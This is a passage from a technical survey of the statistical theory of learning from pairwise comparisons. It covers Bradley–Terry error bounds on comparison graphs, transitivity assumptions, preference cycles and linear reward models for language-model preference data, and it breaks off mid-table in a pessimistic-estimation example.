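The same paper tested the advice on a crowdsourcing platform with three tasks: judging the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. The researchers recruited 140 workers per task and assigned each at random to one of five graphs. The complete graph generally gave the smallest error and the path the largest, even though people's judgments may not follow the model the theorems assume.

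### Ten items and 1,000 comparisons

The bounds leave open how pessimistic the spectral gap is on a particular graph. Suppose ten items have equal true scores and judges make 1,000 comparisons, spread evenly over the edges of the graph. Every comparison then carries the maximum information, 1/4, so the information matrix is nL/4. With this much data the errors have approximately the inverse of that matrix as their covariance, and the total squared error is about

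4 tr(L⁺)/n = (4/n) Σ 1/λ_i.

Replacing every λ_i by λ₂ gives an upper bound that uses only the spectral gap, 4(d − 1)/(λ₂n).

| Graph | Comparisons per pair | Spectral gap | Bound from the gap | Total squared error | Standard error of the gap between the farthest two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 | 0.222 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Star | 111 | 0.111 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Path | 111 | 0.011 | 3.31 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

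For the complete graph, all nonzero eigenvalues are equal and the bound is exact. For the path, the bound is 5.6 times too large. The path's nonzero eigenvalues start at 0.011, 0.042 and 0.092 and rise to 0.434, so only a few kinds of error are hard to detect. The hardest to detect is a slow drift, where scores are too high at one end and too low at the other but the differences between neighbors are nearly right. The bound treats all nine kinds of error as equally hard to detect as this one. The overestimate grows with the number of items and reaches a factor of about 600 for a path of 1,000 items.

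Shah and colleagues prove that tr(L⁺)/n is the right rate, up to constants, when judges report the difference between two items' scores, with normal noise, instead of just naming a winner. They conjecture that the same rate holds for models like Bradley–Terry.

### Comparisons as resistors

*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx et al., 2019) describes the graph by its electrical resistance, which uses all the eigenvalues. Each comparison becomes a one-ohm resistor between the two items, and the effective resistance R_ij is the resistance measured between items i and j across the whole network. When all scores are equal, the variance of the estimated gap between i and j is about 4R_ij. Adding up R_ij over all pairs and dividing by d gives tr(L⁺)/n, so the total squared error can also be written in terms of resistance.

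The usual rules for circuits then apply. On the path, each of the nine links is 111 resistors in parallel, with a resistance of 0.009. The links are in series, so the resistance between the two ends is 0.081, and the standard error of the gap is √(4 × 0.081) = 0.57. In the complete graph, a pair has only 22 direct comparisons, which alone would give a standard error of 0.42. The eight routes through a third item together conduct four times as well as the direct link, and including them reduces the standard error to 0.19.

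Neighbors on the path also have a standard error of 0.19. On any connected graph, the average resistance between the two items of a comparison is (d − 1)/n, here 0.009. This also explains why the data-weighted error does not depend on the graph. The graph does determine how well the comparisons predict results for pairs that judges did not compare.

When the scores differ, each comparison has a conductance proportional to its information, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. A comparison that goes the same way 99 times in 100 has about 25 times the resistance of an even one, so even a short chain of lopsided comparisons gives an imprecise estimate of the score difference between the items at its ends.

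Hendrickx and colleagues fit the scores by least squares rather than maximum likelihood, using the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses for each pair as a noisy measurement of the score gap. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, report that this line of work reached an upper bound on the error that matches a lower bound for each individual graph, up to constant factors. This error is the angle between the estimated and true vectors of strengths. Like the total squared error, it can be small even when the estimate for one item is badly wrong.

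### The worst item on an uneven graph

A bound on the total squared error also bounds the worst item's squared error, since one item's squared error can't exceed the total, but only loosely. For a complete graph, it overstates the worst squared error by a factor of roughly d/ln d, or about 145 for d = 1,000 items.

Li and colleagues proved a bound designed for the worst item. It applies to any connected graph, provided each chosen pair has enough comparisons, and uses a small penalty to keep the scores finite. If the range of the scores is moderate,

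largest error ≤ C [(k_max/k_min) √d + √(k_max ln d)] / (g√m).

Here k_max and k_min are the largest and smallest numbers of opponents any item has, and g is the spectral gap of the graph when every chosen pair counts once. The constant grows exponentially with the largest score gap between items that judges compared, and that gap can be much smaller than the full range of scores. This helps in a league where players mostly meet others of similar strength.

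The bound is loose on many graphs. On a random graph that includes each pair with probability q, it exceeds the best possible order by a factor of 1/√q. On a barbell it requires more than d⁵ ln d comparisons, about 46 billion for 100 items. A resistance calculation suggests that far fewer would be enough. With equal scores and 100 comparisons of each chosen pair (245,100 in all), the standard error of the gap between two items on opposite sides is about 0.21, and nearly all of it comes from the single pair joining the two sides. Li and colleagues' own remedy for such bottlenecks is to estimate overlapping parts of the graph separately and add up their errors.

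Adding comparisons can make several of these bounds worse. In *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues start from a random graph and let an adversary add pairs. In one simulation with 200 items, they take two groups, each with a third of the items, and add every missing pair within each group. The graph quickly loses its favorable spectrum. To counter this, they weight the comparisons to make the graph more even, and they bound the largest error on any item for the weighted maximum-likelihood estimate.

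Uneven comparisons can weaken the error bound without making the estimate worse. Suppose judges compare every pair of ten equal items 20 times, then compare every pair within the first five items and within the last five another 200 times. The degree-normalized gap falls from 1.11 to 0.20 because comparisons across the two groups are now a smaller share of the total, yet the total squared error also falls, from 0.18 to 0.05. The gap of the Laplacian of counts stays at 200, and adding comparisons can never lower it.

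In *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026), Lee, Makur and Singh still use the normalized scale for Rank Centrality. They show that the unmodified method keeps the worst-item bounds known for uniform sampling if the normalized gap stays above a constant and the comparisons meet a condition on how unevenly they vary.

### Two theorems from October 2026

In September 2026 Fang and colleagues listed a unified theory for uneven graphs, including uniform consistency, as a fundamental open problem. Two papers dated October 6 supply much of it. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, prove that if Λ = nλ₂ is at least a constant times b² ln d, then with high probability

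largest error ≤ C b (ln d)^1.5/√Λ,

where b is again the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. The result holds for both maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality, and comes with a formalization in the proof checker Lean. The numbers of opponents do not appear.

For maximum likelihood, the proof counts the items whose error is above a threshold. The threshold starts at the median error and rises in steps of a, where a is a constant times b√(ln d/Λ). Each step removes at least three quarters of the items that were above the threshold. At most half the items start above the median, so with 1,000 items none are left after five steps, and the largest error is within 5a of the median. The same argument works below the median. The number of steps grows like ln d, which is why the bound has an extra factor of ln d compared with the best rate for random graphs.

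Yang and Ma also let an adversary see the outcomes of an initial set of comparisons before choosing more. The bound still holds, with Λ computed from all the data, as long as the initial set alone was well enough connected. This relaxes the usual assumption that the choice of pairs does not depend on the results, but the bound still does not cover knockout tournaments, which have no such initial set.

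To illustrate the role of the gap, they resampled votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare language models. Two designs started from the same kind of random graph on 30 models. The local design then added comparisons within fixed groups of three, while the global design added random pairings among all 30. At 1,650 comparisons, every model had taken part in 110 under either design. The median Λ was 8.0 for the local design and 95.0 for the global one, and the global design had the smaller worst-item error.

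Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for each pair separately. For a bounded range of scores and Λ well above (ln d)²,

error in the gap between i and j ≤ C [√(R_ij ln d) + (ln d)²/Λ].

The term with R_ij is the error that the resistance calculation predicts. The term with Λ covers the error that calculation misses because the likelihood equations are not linear. On the barbell, this theorem and Yang and Ma's both reduce the required number of comparisons from order d⁵ to order d³, ignoring logarithms.

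The next table compares results on random graphs whose pairs have unequal chances of selection, ranging from q to ρq. The range of scores and the number of comparisons per chosen pair are both bounded. The table uses a = √(ln d/(dq)), the best possible order of the error when all chances are equal. All rows assume that dq is at least of order ln d, and all but the last come from a comparison by Yang and Ma.

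| Result | Estimate | Order of the largest error | Further condition, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Penalized maximum likelihood | √ρ·a + ρ/(q√d) | dq² ≥ ρ² and dq ≥ ρ ln d |
| Yang, Chen and colleagues | Maximum likelihood | a | dq ≥ ρ⁴ (ln d)² |
| Yang, Chen and colleagues | Weighted maximum likelihood | a | dq ≥ (ln d)³ |
| Lee, Makur and Singh | Rank Centrality | a | ρ bounded |
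| Yang and Ma | Maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality | a ln d | None |
| Han, Luo and Xu | Maximum likelihood | a + a² ln d | dq well above (ln d)² |

With ρ = 10, the factor ρ⁴ is 10,000, so the 2024 condition for ordinary maximum likelihood excludes most sparse graphs that are even moderately uneven. The October theorems place no limit on ρ.

### Gaps in real data

Fang and colleagues measured the degree-normalized gap of three real datasets after removing items with few comparisons. The gap is 0.053 for men's professional tennis (1,103 players and about 125,000 matches), 0.532 for fights among 52 vervet monkeys, and 0.359 for students' answers in an algebra course. A simulated random graph of 1,000 items has a gap of 0.665 with only about 16,500 comparisons.

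The tennis data have many more comparisons per player than the simulation, but they span several decades, and players from the 1980s connect to those of the 2020s only through the generations between them. Measured by the gap, tennis is about as poorly connected as a path of ten items, which has a gap of 0.060 on the same scale. The number of comparisons per item that Rank Centrality's original theorem requires grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is about 157 times as large at 0.053 as at 0.665, even before allowing for uneven numbers of opponents.

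The algebra data are uneven in a different way. Their normalized gap is reasonably large, but the largest number of comparisons for one item is 326 times the gap of the count Laplacian, compared with 3.4 times in the simulation. Describing both kinds of unevenness therefore takes more than one number.

Preference datasets for language models are the extreme case because most responses appear in only one comparison, which makes the spectral gap zero. When rewards are computed from features, the covariance matrix of feature differences replaces the Laplacian.

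### Why heavily compared items can still be wrong

The October theorems establish when all errors go to zero on a broad class of uneven graphs, but their constants still grow exponentially with the range of the scores, and their logarithmic factors may not be necessary. Confidence intervals are a larger obstacle because, as Fang and colleagues note, slowly converging estimates for items with few comparisons can also slow convergence for items with many.

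Suppose, for example, that judges compare each of N items once with each of two popular items, A and B, and make no other comparisons. An item that beat both or lost to both gives no information about A against B, because its fitted score goes to plus or minus infinity. An item that lost to A and beat B gets a fitted score halfway between those of A and B. If ĝ is the fitted gap between A and B, such an item contributes sigmoid(ĝ/2)² to the likelihood, and an item with the opposite results contributes sigmoid(−ĝ/2)². The likelihood is therefore largest when sigmoid(ĝ/2) equals the share of these split items that favor A.

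Under the Bradley–Terry model, that share tends to sigmoid(g), where g is the true gap, so the fitted gap tends to 2g. If A is truly 1 better than B, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap approaches 2 as N grows. The effective resistance between A and B is 2/N and goes to zero, so an interval based on it would shrink around the wrong value.

Repeating each comparison m times reduces this problem slowly. For this graph, Han, Luo and Xu bound the error in the gap between A and B by a random part of order √(ln d/(dm)) plus a remainder of order (ln d)²/m, and show that the bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. The remainder depends on how often judges compared the other items, and adding more of those items doesn't reduce it. Their theorem on normal errors requires the random part to dominate, which happens on this graph only if m is well above d(ln d)⁴. On other graphs, the condition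 can hold for one pair of items and fail for another.

In this example, a different estimator avoids the bias by treating each item with split results as one direct comparison of A with B and discarding the rest. The probability that such a comparison favors A is exactly sigmoid(g), so the ordinary estimate of the gap converges to the true gap. Yang and Ma use this method on exam data, where the questions correspond to A and B and the students correspond to the other items. They pair each student's answers at random, keep the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and apply Rank Centrality to the resulting comparisons between questions.

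## Guarantees without a fixed formula for choice (2015 to 2026)

The guarantees so far assume that each item has a score and that a known link function turns scores into choice probabilities. Work from 2015 onwards drops that formula but keeps the finite list of d items. It estimates the matrix P, whose entry P_ij is the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j, with P_ji = 1 − P_ij. Fang and colleagues point out that such a matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free entries, while a model with one score per item has only d − 1 free parameters. For 1,000 items, that is 499,500 against 999. Unless the entries are related in some way, comparisons of one pair carry no information about any other pair.

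### Strong stochastic transitivity

The usual assumption is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires an order of the items such that, whenever i stands above j,

P_ik ≥ P_jk for every item k.

Strong transitivity requires the better of two items to do at least as well against every opponent. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. They must then prefer A to C at least 70% of the time, the larger of the two figures. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) lists two weaker conditions. Moderate transitivity requires only the smaller figure, 60%, and weak transitivity requires 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, judges would prefer A to C about 78% of the time.

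Both models satisfy the strong condition, as does any model that applies a nondecreasing link to the difference in rewards. If r(i) ≥ r(j), then r(i) − r(k) ≥ r(j) − r(k), and the link preserves this inequality.

The converse fails. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. Buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 to car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 to car 4 always. Because 6/8 exceeds 5/8, a model with scores requires r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4). Rearranging gives r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4), so buyers should prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as often as car 2 to car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1. Such preferences could easily arise if buyers usually choose by comfort but always choose a car that goes at least 10 kilometers further per liter.

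The same paper proves that some transitive matrices stay a constant average distance away from every score-based model, whatever its link function. In simulations on matrices of this kind, the error of a fitted Thurstone model did not shrink as the number of items grew. The same happened when the better item in every pair won 90% of the time.

### Estimating the whole matrix

Suppose judges compare every pair of d items once, and the error is the average squared difference between estimated and true probabilities over all d² entries. Shah and colleagues prove that the minimax error under strong transitivity lies between c/d and C(ln d)²/d. For a known link such as the sigmoid, the order is 1/d, so giving up the formula increases the error by at most logarithmic factors. One comparison per pair gives n ≈ d²/2 comparisons, so 1/d is the familiar rate d/n up to a constant. The rate is still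 d/n, up to logarithms, when judges compare only a random share of the pairs.

The lower bound comes from a simple family of matrices. In each matrix, the better item always wins, except that each item beats the one just below it with some probability between 1/2 and 1. A single comparison gives little information about such a probability, so about d entries each have a squared error of constant size. Averaging the squared error over all d² entries gives a lower bound of order 1/d.

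The upper bound comes from a least-squares estimator. For each possible order of the items, it finds the matrix that respects the order and lies closest to the observed results, then it keeps the best fit across all orders. Finding the matrix for one order is a convex problem, but ten items have 3.6 million orders and twenty have 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Shah and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can compute this estimate in polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than a power of d.

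Their fast alternative treats the results as a matrix of zeros and ones and splits it into simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. It lowers every singular value by 2.1√d, drops the patterns that reach zero because they could be noise, and adds up the rest. The error is of order 1/√d, and a matching lower bound shows that this method cannot have a better rate. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) presents the first polynomial-time method with a faster rate, d^(−3/4). *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2023) reaches d^(−5/6), slightly improving a result of Liu and Moitra. Its method repeatedly looks for opponents against which similar items still perform differently, then compares the items by their combined results against those opponents.

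| Method | Order of the average squared error | Value at d = 1,000, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares over all orders | 1/d | 0.001 |
| Pilliat and colleagues | d^(−5/6) | 0.003 |
| *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* | d^(−3/4) | 0.006 |
| Lowering the singular values | d^(−1/2) | 0.032 |

The logarithms matter at this size because (ln d)² is 48 for 1,000 items. If the constants were equal, the guarantee for least squares would be better than the one for singular values only above about 5,500 items.

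Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can reach 1/d. Carpentier and Verzelen (2025), in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, report that researchers still conjecture that none can under strong transitivity. Researchers had conjectured a similar gap between fast algorithms and the best possible rate for a more general model, in which experts have the same order of ability on every question but the questions have no order of difficulty. Pilliat and colleagues disproved that conjecture. In the general model with as many questions as experts, the best possible rate for recovering the order is d^(−5/6), so any improvement on it under strong transitivity must use the extra structure of that condition.

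Shah and colleagues prove that under the weaker assumptions of moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error of any estimator is almost as large as with no assumption.

### Counting wins

Finding the best items is easier than estimating the whole matrix. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and Wainwright (2015) rank items by number of wins. The target is τ_i = (1/d) Σ_j P_ij, the probability that item i beats an opponent drawn at random. Under strong transitivity, ordering the items by τ agrees with the underlying order.

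Let Δ be the difference in τ between the k-th and the (k + 1)-th best items, and let c be the average number of comparisons per item. If

Δ ≥ 8 √(ln d/c),

counting wins finds the correct top k with probability at least 1 − d^(−14). If the gap may be as small as one seventh of √(ln d/c), every method fails with probability at least 1/7 in some case, even when judges follow Bradley–Terry. Counting therefore needs the optimal number of comparisons up to a constant, but the constant is large. For 1,000 items and Δ = 0.1, the first condition requires about 44,000 comparisons per item, while the second rules out success only below about 14.

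The theorem places no condition on P, not even weak transitivity, but it does require a design in which every pair has the same chance of comparison, independently of the others. Otherwise, an item can win often just because its opponents are weak. Under Bradley–Terry, an item with reward 1 wins only 27% of its comparisons against opponents with reward 2, while an item with reward 0 wins 73% against opponents with reward −1. Counting wins would rank the worse item higher. Maximum likelihood corrects for the opponents' strength, but it needs a link function to do so.

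When transitivity fails, τ may also be the wrong target. Suppose judges prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to each of eight other items 60% of the time, and B to each of those eight 99% of the time. B has the higher average, 0.89 against 0.58, although a majority prefers A to every other item.

### Why an order is not a reward

Knowing the order of the responses is enough to pick the best one from a list. It is not enough to determine how much reward a wrong choice would lose, or whether a better average response is worth a small chance of a bad one. Even a perfectly estimated matrix P may not settle these questions.

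Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 80%. Let a be the reward gap between A and B, and b the gap between B and C. If the link can be any increasing curve, any positive a smaller than b fits, because such a curve can pass through 0.6 at a, 0.7 at b and 0.8 at a + b. A policy that returns A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has a higher expected reward than one that always returns B only if a/b exceeds 2/3. The probabilities allow any ratio between 0 and 1, so they don't determine which policy is better. Comparing more items narrows the range of possible ratios but in general does not fix the ratio exactly.

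*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates both the scores and the link by updating each in turn. The method improves the scores by gradient steps while the link is fixed. It then fixes the scores, sorts the pairs by score gap, and averages neighboring win rates that are out of order until the rates never fall as the gap grows. The fit to the data never gets worse, but the problem is no longer convex, so the procedure can stop at a poor solution. The fitted link can also have flat stretches where different score gaps predict the same probability, so Yamasaki ranks the items by average predicted win probability instead of by score.

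### An unknown link and an outside measurement

A measurement from outside the comparisons can supply the missing scale. In *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) assume that item i beats item j with probability F(r(i) − r(j) + x), where F is unknown and x is a number recorded for each comparison. If the items are products and x is a difference in price, for example, the rewards are in units of money. The model can also include other covariates.

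To see how this works, suppose x is equally likely to take any value between −U and U. Item i wins if r(i) − r(j) + x exceeds a noise term ε with mean zero. Let y be 1 if i wins and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

the average of 2U(y − s) is r(i) − r(j).

This is because, for a given ε, the results y and s differ only when x lies between 0 and ε − (r(i) − r(j)). The share of such values times 2U is the length of that interval, which counts as positive if i gains wins and negative if i loses them. The average is therefore r(i) − r(j) − ε, and the noise cancels over many comparisons. Song and colleagues also allow other distributions of x. They estimate the distribution from the data and then fit the scores by least squares.

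The range of x must cover every combination of reward gap and noise, without holes. Suppose the noise stays between −1 and 1, and x always lies between 2 and 5 or between −5 and −2. Then the sign of x determines the outcome of every comparison, so a reward gap of 0.1 produces the same data as a gap of 1.

Under these conditions, Song and colleagues identify the rewards up to a shift and a scale, which the effect of x then fixes. For designs in which judges compare every pair a fixed number of times, they prove that the largest error goes to zero and that the errors are approximately normal. In simulations with normal noise, about 100 items and one comparison per pair, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.28 relative to a reference item, and 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 97% of the time. If the link were known, the information in the comparisons would imply a standard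 deviation of about 0.20, so leaving the link free nearly doubled the variance. Typical preference data for language models include no such x.

### Testing the model on data

Another option is to keep the formula and check whether it fits. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test whether any set of scores explains the data under a given link. They fit the scores to half of the comparisons, use the other half to estimate the squared distance between the true and predicted probabilities, and reject the model if the estimate is large. If judges compare every pair of d items m times, the test detects an average deviation of order 1/√(dm), and no test can do better by more than a constant factor.

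The test works even when the comparison graph is disconnected, because it uses only predictions for pairs that judges compared. However, a pair contributes to the measured distance only if judges compared it at least three times, which rules out most data used to train reward models.

Makur and Singh applied the test to a public leaderboard of chatbots, repeating it over many random splits of the data. For small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, the test statistic exceeded the rejection threshold in only about 10% of splits, and Makur and Singh judged that the model fits a group of about nine well. For 21 chatbots, the statistic exceeded the threshold in about 60% of splits under either link. The cause could be intransitive preferences, the wrong link or something else. The analysis treated "i shown first" and "j shown first" as separate comparisons, so a tendency to favor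 the first response would also worsen the model's fit.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that a deviation of order 1/√d from the Bradley–Terry model is enough to make its ranking disagree with the ranking by average win probability. Other tests check transitivity directly. According to *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026), the theory behind earlier tests of this kind assumed that no preference probability equals 1/2.

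### Cycles from pooled preferences

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every individual's preferences are consistent. Suppose one third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no exact ties, a reward function that agrees with every majority exists if and only if there is no such cycle. This condition is much weaker than Bradley–Terry because it depends only on which response in each pair the majority prefers.

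With three responses, people can hold six different rankings, and Liu, Long and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among these rankings produce a cycle. If at least three labelers each draw a ranking at random, the probability of a cycle among N responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂N), which approaches 1 as N grows. The result also holds when some responses are better than others. In this case, each labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to fixed weights that stay between two positive limits.

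The paper concludes that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but the theorem concerns the majorities within a fixed panel of labelers. In the version with weights w, a randomly drawn labeler ranks i above j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j), which is exactly Bradley–Terry with reward ln w. The labelers' population therefore has a correct reward function and no cycles. Cycles appear in the panel because the list of responses contains more near ties as it grows, and the majority of a small panel will get some of those the wrong way round. A single cycle also counts as failure, even if a reward function orders almost all other pairs correctly. The example with three equal groups is a more serious problem for reward models, because there the population itself has a cycle, and collecting more labels cannot remove it.

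There can be a clear best response even when other responses form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a majority prefers a fourth to each of them. But such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses, N, grows. With three labelers and bounded weights, the probability that one exists falls like 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The probabilities can still be estimated directly when preferences contain cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) assumes, instead of transitivity, that a few patterns approximately describe the whole probability matrix, and bounds the estimation error under that assumption. This gives a prediction for each pair, but the predictions may not correspond to a single reward for each response.

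## Rewards computed from features of the response (2023 to 2025)

HH-RLHF is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose between two responses to the same conversation. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public leaderboard of language models, lists HH-RLHF at 338,704 conversations, or about 169,000 comparisons of two conversations each. Connecting all 338,704 responses through random pairs would take about 2.2 million comparisons, more than ten times as many as the dataset has.

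A developer who only wants to choose among responses to the same prompt does not need links between prompts, but the estimated gap between two responses compared only once is still infinite. Scoring each response separately also gives no information about responses that nobody has compared, and a language model constantly produces new responses.

The leaderboard, which gives one score to each language model, has no such shortage of comparisons. In January 2024 it had 243,329 conversations over 50 models, or nearly 10,000 per model and about 200 per pair. Only about 100 random pairs are needed to connect the comparison graph of 50 models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that even with this much data, biased comparisons or a fragmented graph can distort the scores.

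Reward models compensate for the shortage of comparisons by computing every score with the same function. As Fang and colleagues note, this function also predicts preferences for prompts and responses that were not in the data. A comparison of two answers about cooking can make the score of an answer about chemistry more accurate, to the extent that the answers share features. The comparison graph no longer has to be connected, but the compared pairs must differ in enough ways to show how each feature affects the reward.

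### A reward that is linear in known features

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward of response A is

r(A) = θ·φ(A),

where φ(A) is a known list of d numbers describing the prompt and the response, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. (From here on, d is the number of features.) In a language model, φ would be the output of the network without its last layer. Training normally changes φ too, as it did for InstructGPT, but the theory keeps φ fixed and estimates only θ. It also assumes that φ(A) has length at most L and θ has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

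For comparison i, let z_i be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The model's preference probability is sigmoid(θ·z_i), so the data provide information about θ only through these differences. Their covariance matrix is

S = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ.

If Δ is the error in the weights, ΔᵀSΔ is the average squared error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, then S is the Laplacian and ΔᵀSΔ is the data-weighted error from the theory with one score per item.

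Suppose, for example, that the reward depends on the number of correct facts in a response and on its length in pages. A developer has 1,000 comparisons, and no response appears twice. In half of them, the two responses differ by one fact and have the same length, and in the other half they differ by one page and have the same number of facts. The comparison graph consists of 1,000 separate pairs, but S is invertible, with 1/2 in both diagonal positions, so the data determine both weights. If most comparisons are nearly even, the standard error of the reward gap for a new pair with feature difference z is about

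√(4 zᵀS⁻¹z/n).

For a response with one more fact and one more page than the other, this is 0.13. If only ten of the 1,000 comparisons had involved a difference in length, it would be 0.64. If none had, S would not be invertible, and more comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. When each item has its own feature, zᵀS⁻¹z/n (with the pseudo-inverse) is the effective resistance between the two items.

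Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove an earlier guarantee for linear rewards that allows the same item, such as a response, to appear in several comparisons. They draw N items with normally distributed features and compare randomly chosen pairs. Pairs that share an item are correlated, and earlier proofs ignored this, so they held only if each item appeared in a single pair. Kadıoğlu and colleagues show that on the order of dN(ln N)³/ε² comparisons are enough to estimate the weights with error ε, up to a common factor. Their estimator does not require the link function, because for normal features a simple weighted average of the observed differences points in the direction of θ whatever the link.

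Zhu and colleagues treat the compared pairs as given, so the factor N does not appear in their bound. The judgments are then independent even if a response appears in many pairs, and only the winners are random. However, such a bound limits the error in the weights themselves only to the extent that S is far from singular.

### The error bound and the range of rewards

The main lemma of Zhu and colleagues states that, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

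√(Δᵀ(S + λI)Δ) ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

The constant γ is a lower bound on p(1 − p), the information that a comparison carries. The λ term allows for data in which S is not invertible; otherwise, λ can be zero.

The proof compares the curvature of the likelihood with the noise in its gradient, as Shah and colleagues did for item scores, but uses S in place of the Laplacian. Each of the d features contributes at most about 1/n to the squared noise. A standard inequality for sums of squares then bounds the total by (d + ln(1/δ))/n, up to a constant, with probability 1 − δ. The term λB² appears because θ and its estimate are at most 2B apart.

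The paper gives two different values for γ. The lemma states it as 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), but the proof derives the same expression with 2LB in place of LB. The proof is right, because two feature vectors of length L can point in opposite directions, giving rewards of LB and −LB, which differ by 2LB. Later theorems in the paper, on rankings split into pairs and on nonlinear rewards, also use 2LB. With LB = 5, 1/γ² is about 22,600 using the lemma's value and about 485 million using the proof's, so the proof's value requires about 21,000 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

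The larger factor is too pessimistic for large samples. The proof treats the noise in each judgment as if it could always be of size 1, but its variance is p(1 − p), which is tiny for the lopsided pairs that make γ small. Accounting for this replaces 1/γ² with 1/γ when n is large enough, and 1/γ is about 22,000 when computed with 2LB. The printed lemma therefore has nearly the right factor for large samples, although the proof does not establish it.

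Most real comparisons are much closer to even than this worst case. The agreement between InstructGPT's labelers suggested an average information of about 0.14 per comparison. With that figure, 4,096 features and the 169,000 comparisons of HH-RLHF, the typical error in a reward gap would be about

√(4,096/(0.14 × 169,000)) = 0.42,

enough to turn an even match into a predicted 60% preference. This assumes that the true reward is exactly linear in the features, which nothing in the theory guarantees.

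### One lucky win

The example by Zhu and colleagues in which regret stays high however many comparisons accumulate has a single prompt, four responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The responses have these features and rewards:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so only the comparison between responses 2 and 3 gives any information about the first weight. Response 3 has a reward 1 higher than response 2, but response 2 still wins that comparison with probability sigmoid(−1), or 27%.

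Suppose this happens and response 1 wins 5,250 of 10,000 comparisons with response 2. The estimate of the second weight is then 0.10, which is correct. The estimate of the first weight is 1.36 instead of −1, and it would be infinite if the paper did not limit the length of θ to 2. Response 1 has an estimated reward of 1.46 and response 4 has 0.10, so a policy that picks the top-scoring response picks response 1 and loses 1.0 in reward. The data-weighted error is only 0.02 because the misleading pair is one comparison in 10,001.

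More comparisons of the same kind do not help, because none of them involve the first weight. The paper states that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but the printed proof covers only n above 500, because it also requires a moderate estimate of the second weight. That requirement is mostly unnecessary, because whenever the estimated first weight is positive, response 1 scores above response 4 and response 2 above response 3, so the policy picks 1 or 2 regardless of the second weight. In small samples, a long run of wins for response 1 can push the estimated first weight below zero, because the length of θ is limited. Given a win for response 2 over response 3, the probability of such a run is at most about 2%. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

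The data cover the best response well. Response 4 differs from response 3 in the same way as response 1 differs from response 2, and judges have made n − 1 comparisons that test this difference. But the data barely constrain the rewards of the bad responses, so one of them can get the highest estimated reward by chance.

### Pessimistic estimation and coverage

The remedy is to rank policies by a lower confidence bound on their reward instead of by the estimate itself. For a policy whose responses have the average feature vector u, Zhu and colleagues use

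θ̂·(u − v) − w √((u − v)ᵀS⁻¹(u − v)),

where θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, w is the bound on the data-weighted error from the lemma, and v is a fixed reference vector. The term with the square root is a margin for error, which is large for policies that rely on features the comparisons say little about.

The next table applies this to the unlucky sample, with v = 0 and w = 4.9/√n. This w is roughly the 95% bound for two weights when comparisons are close to even.

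| Response | Estimated reward | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 4.90 | −3.44 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 4.90 | −3.54 |
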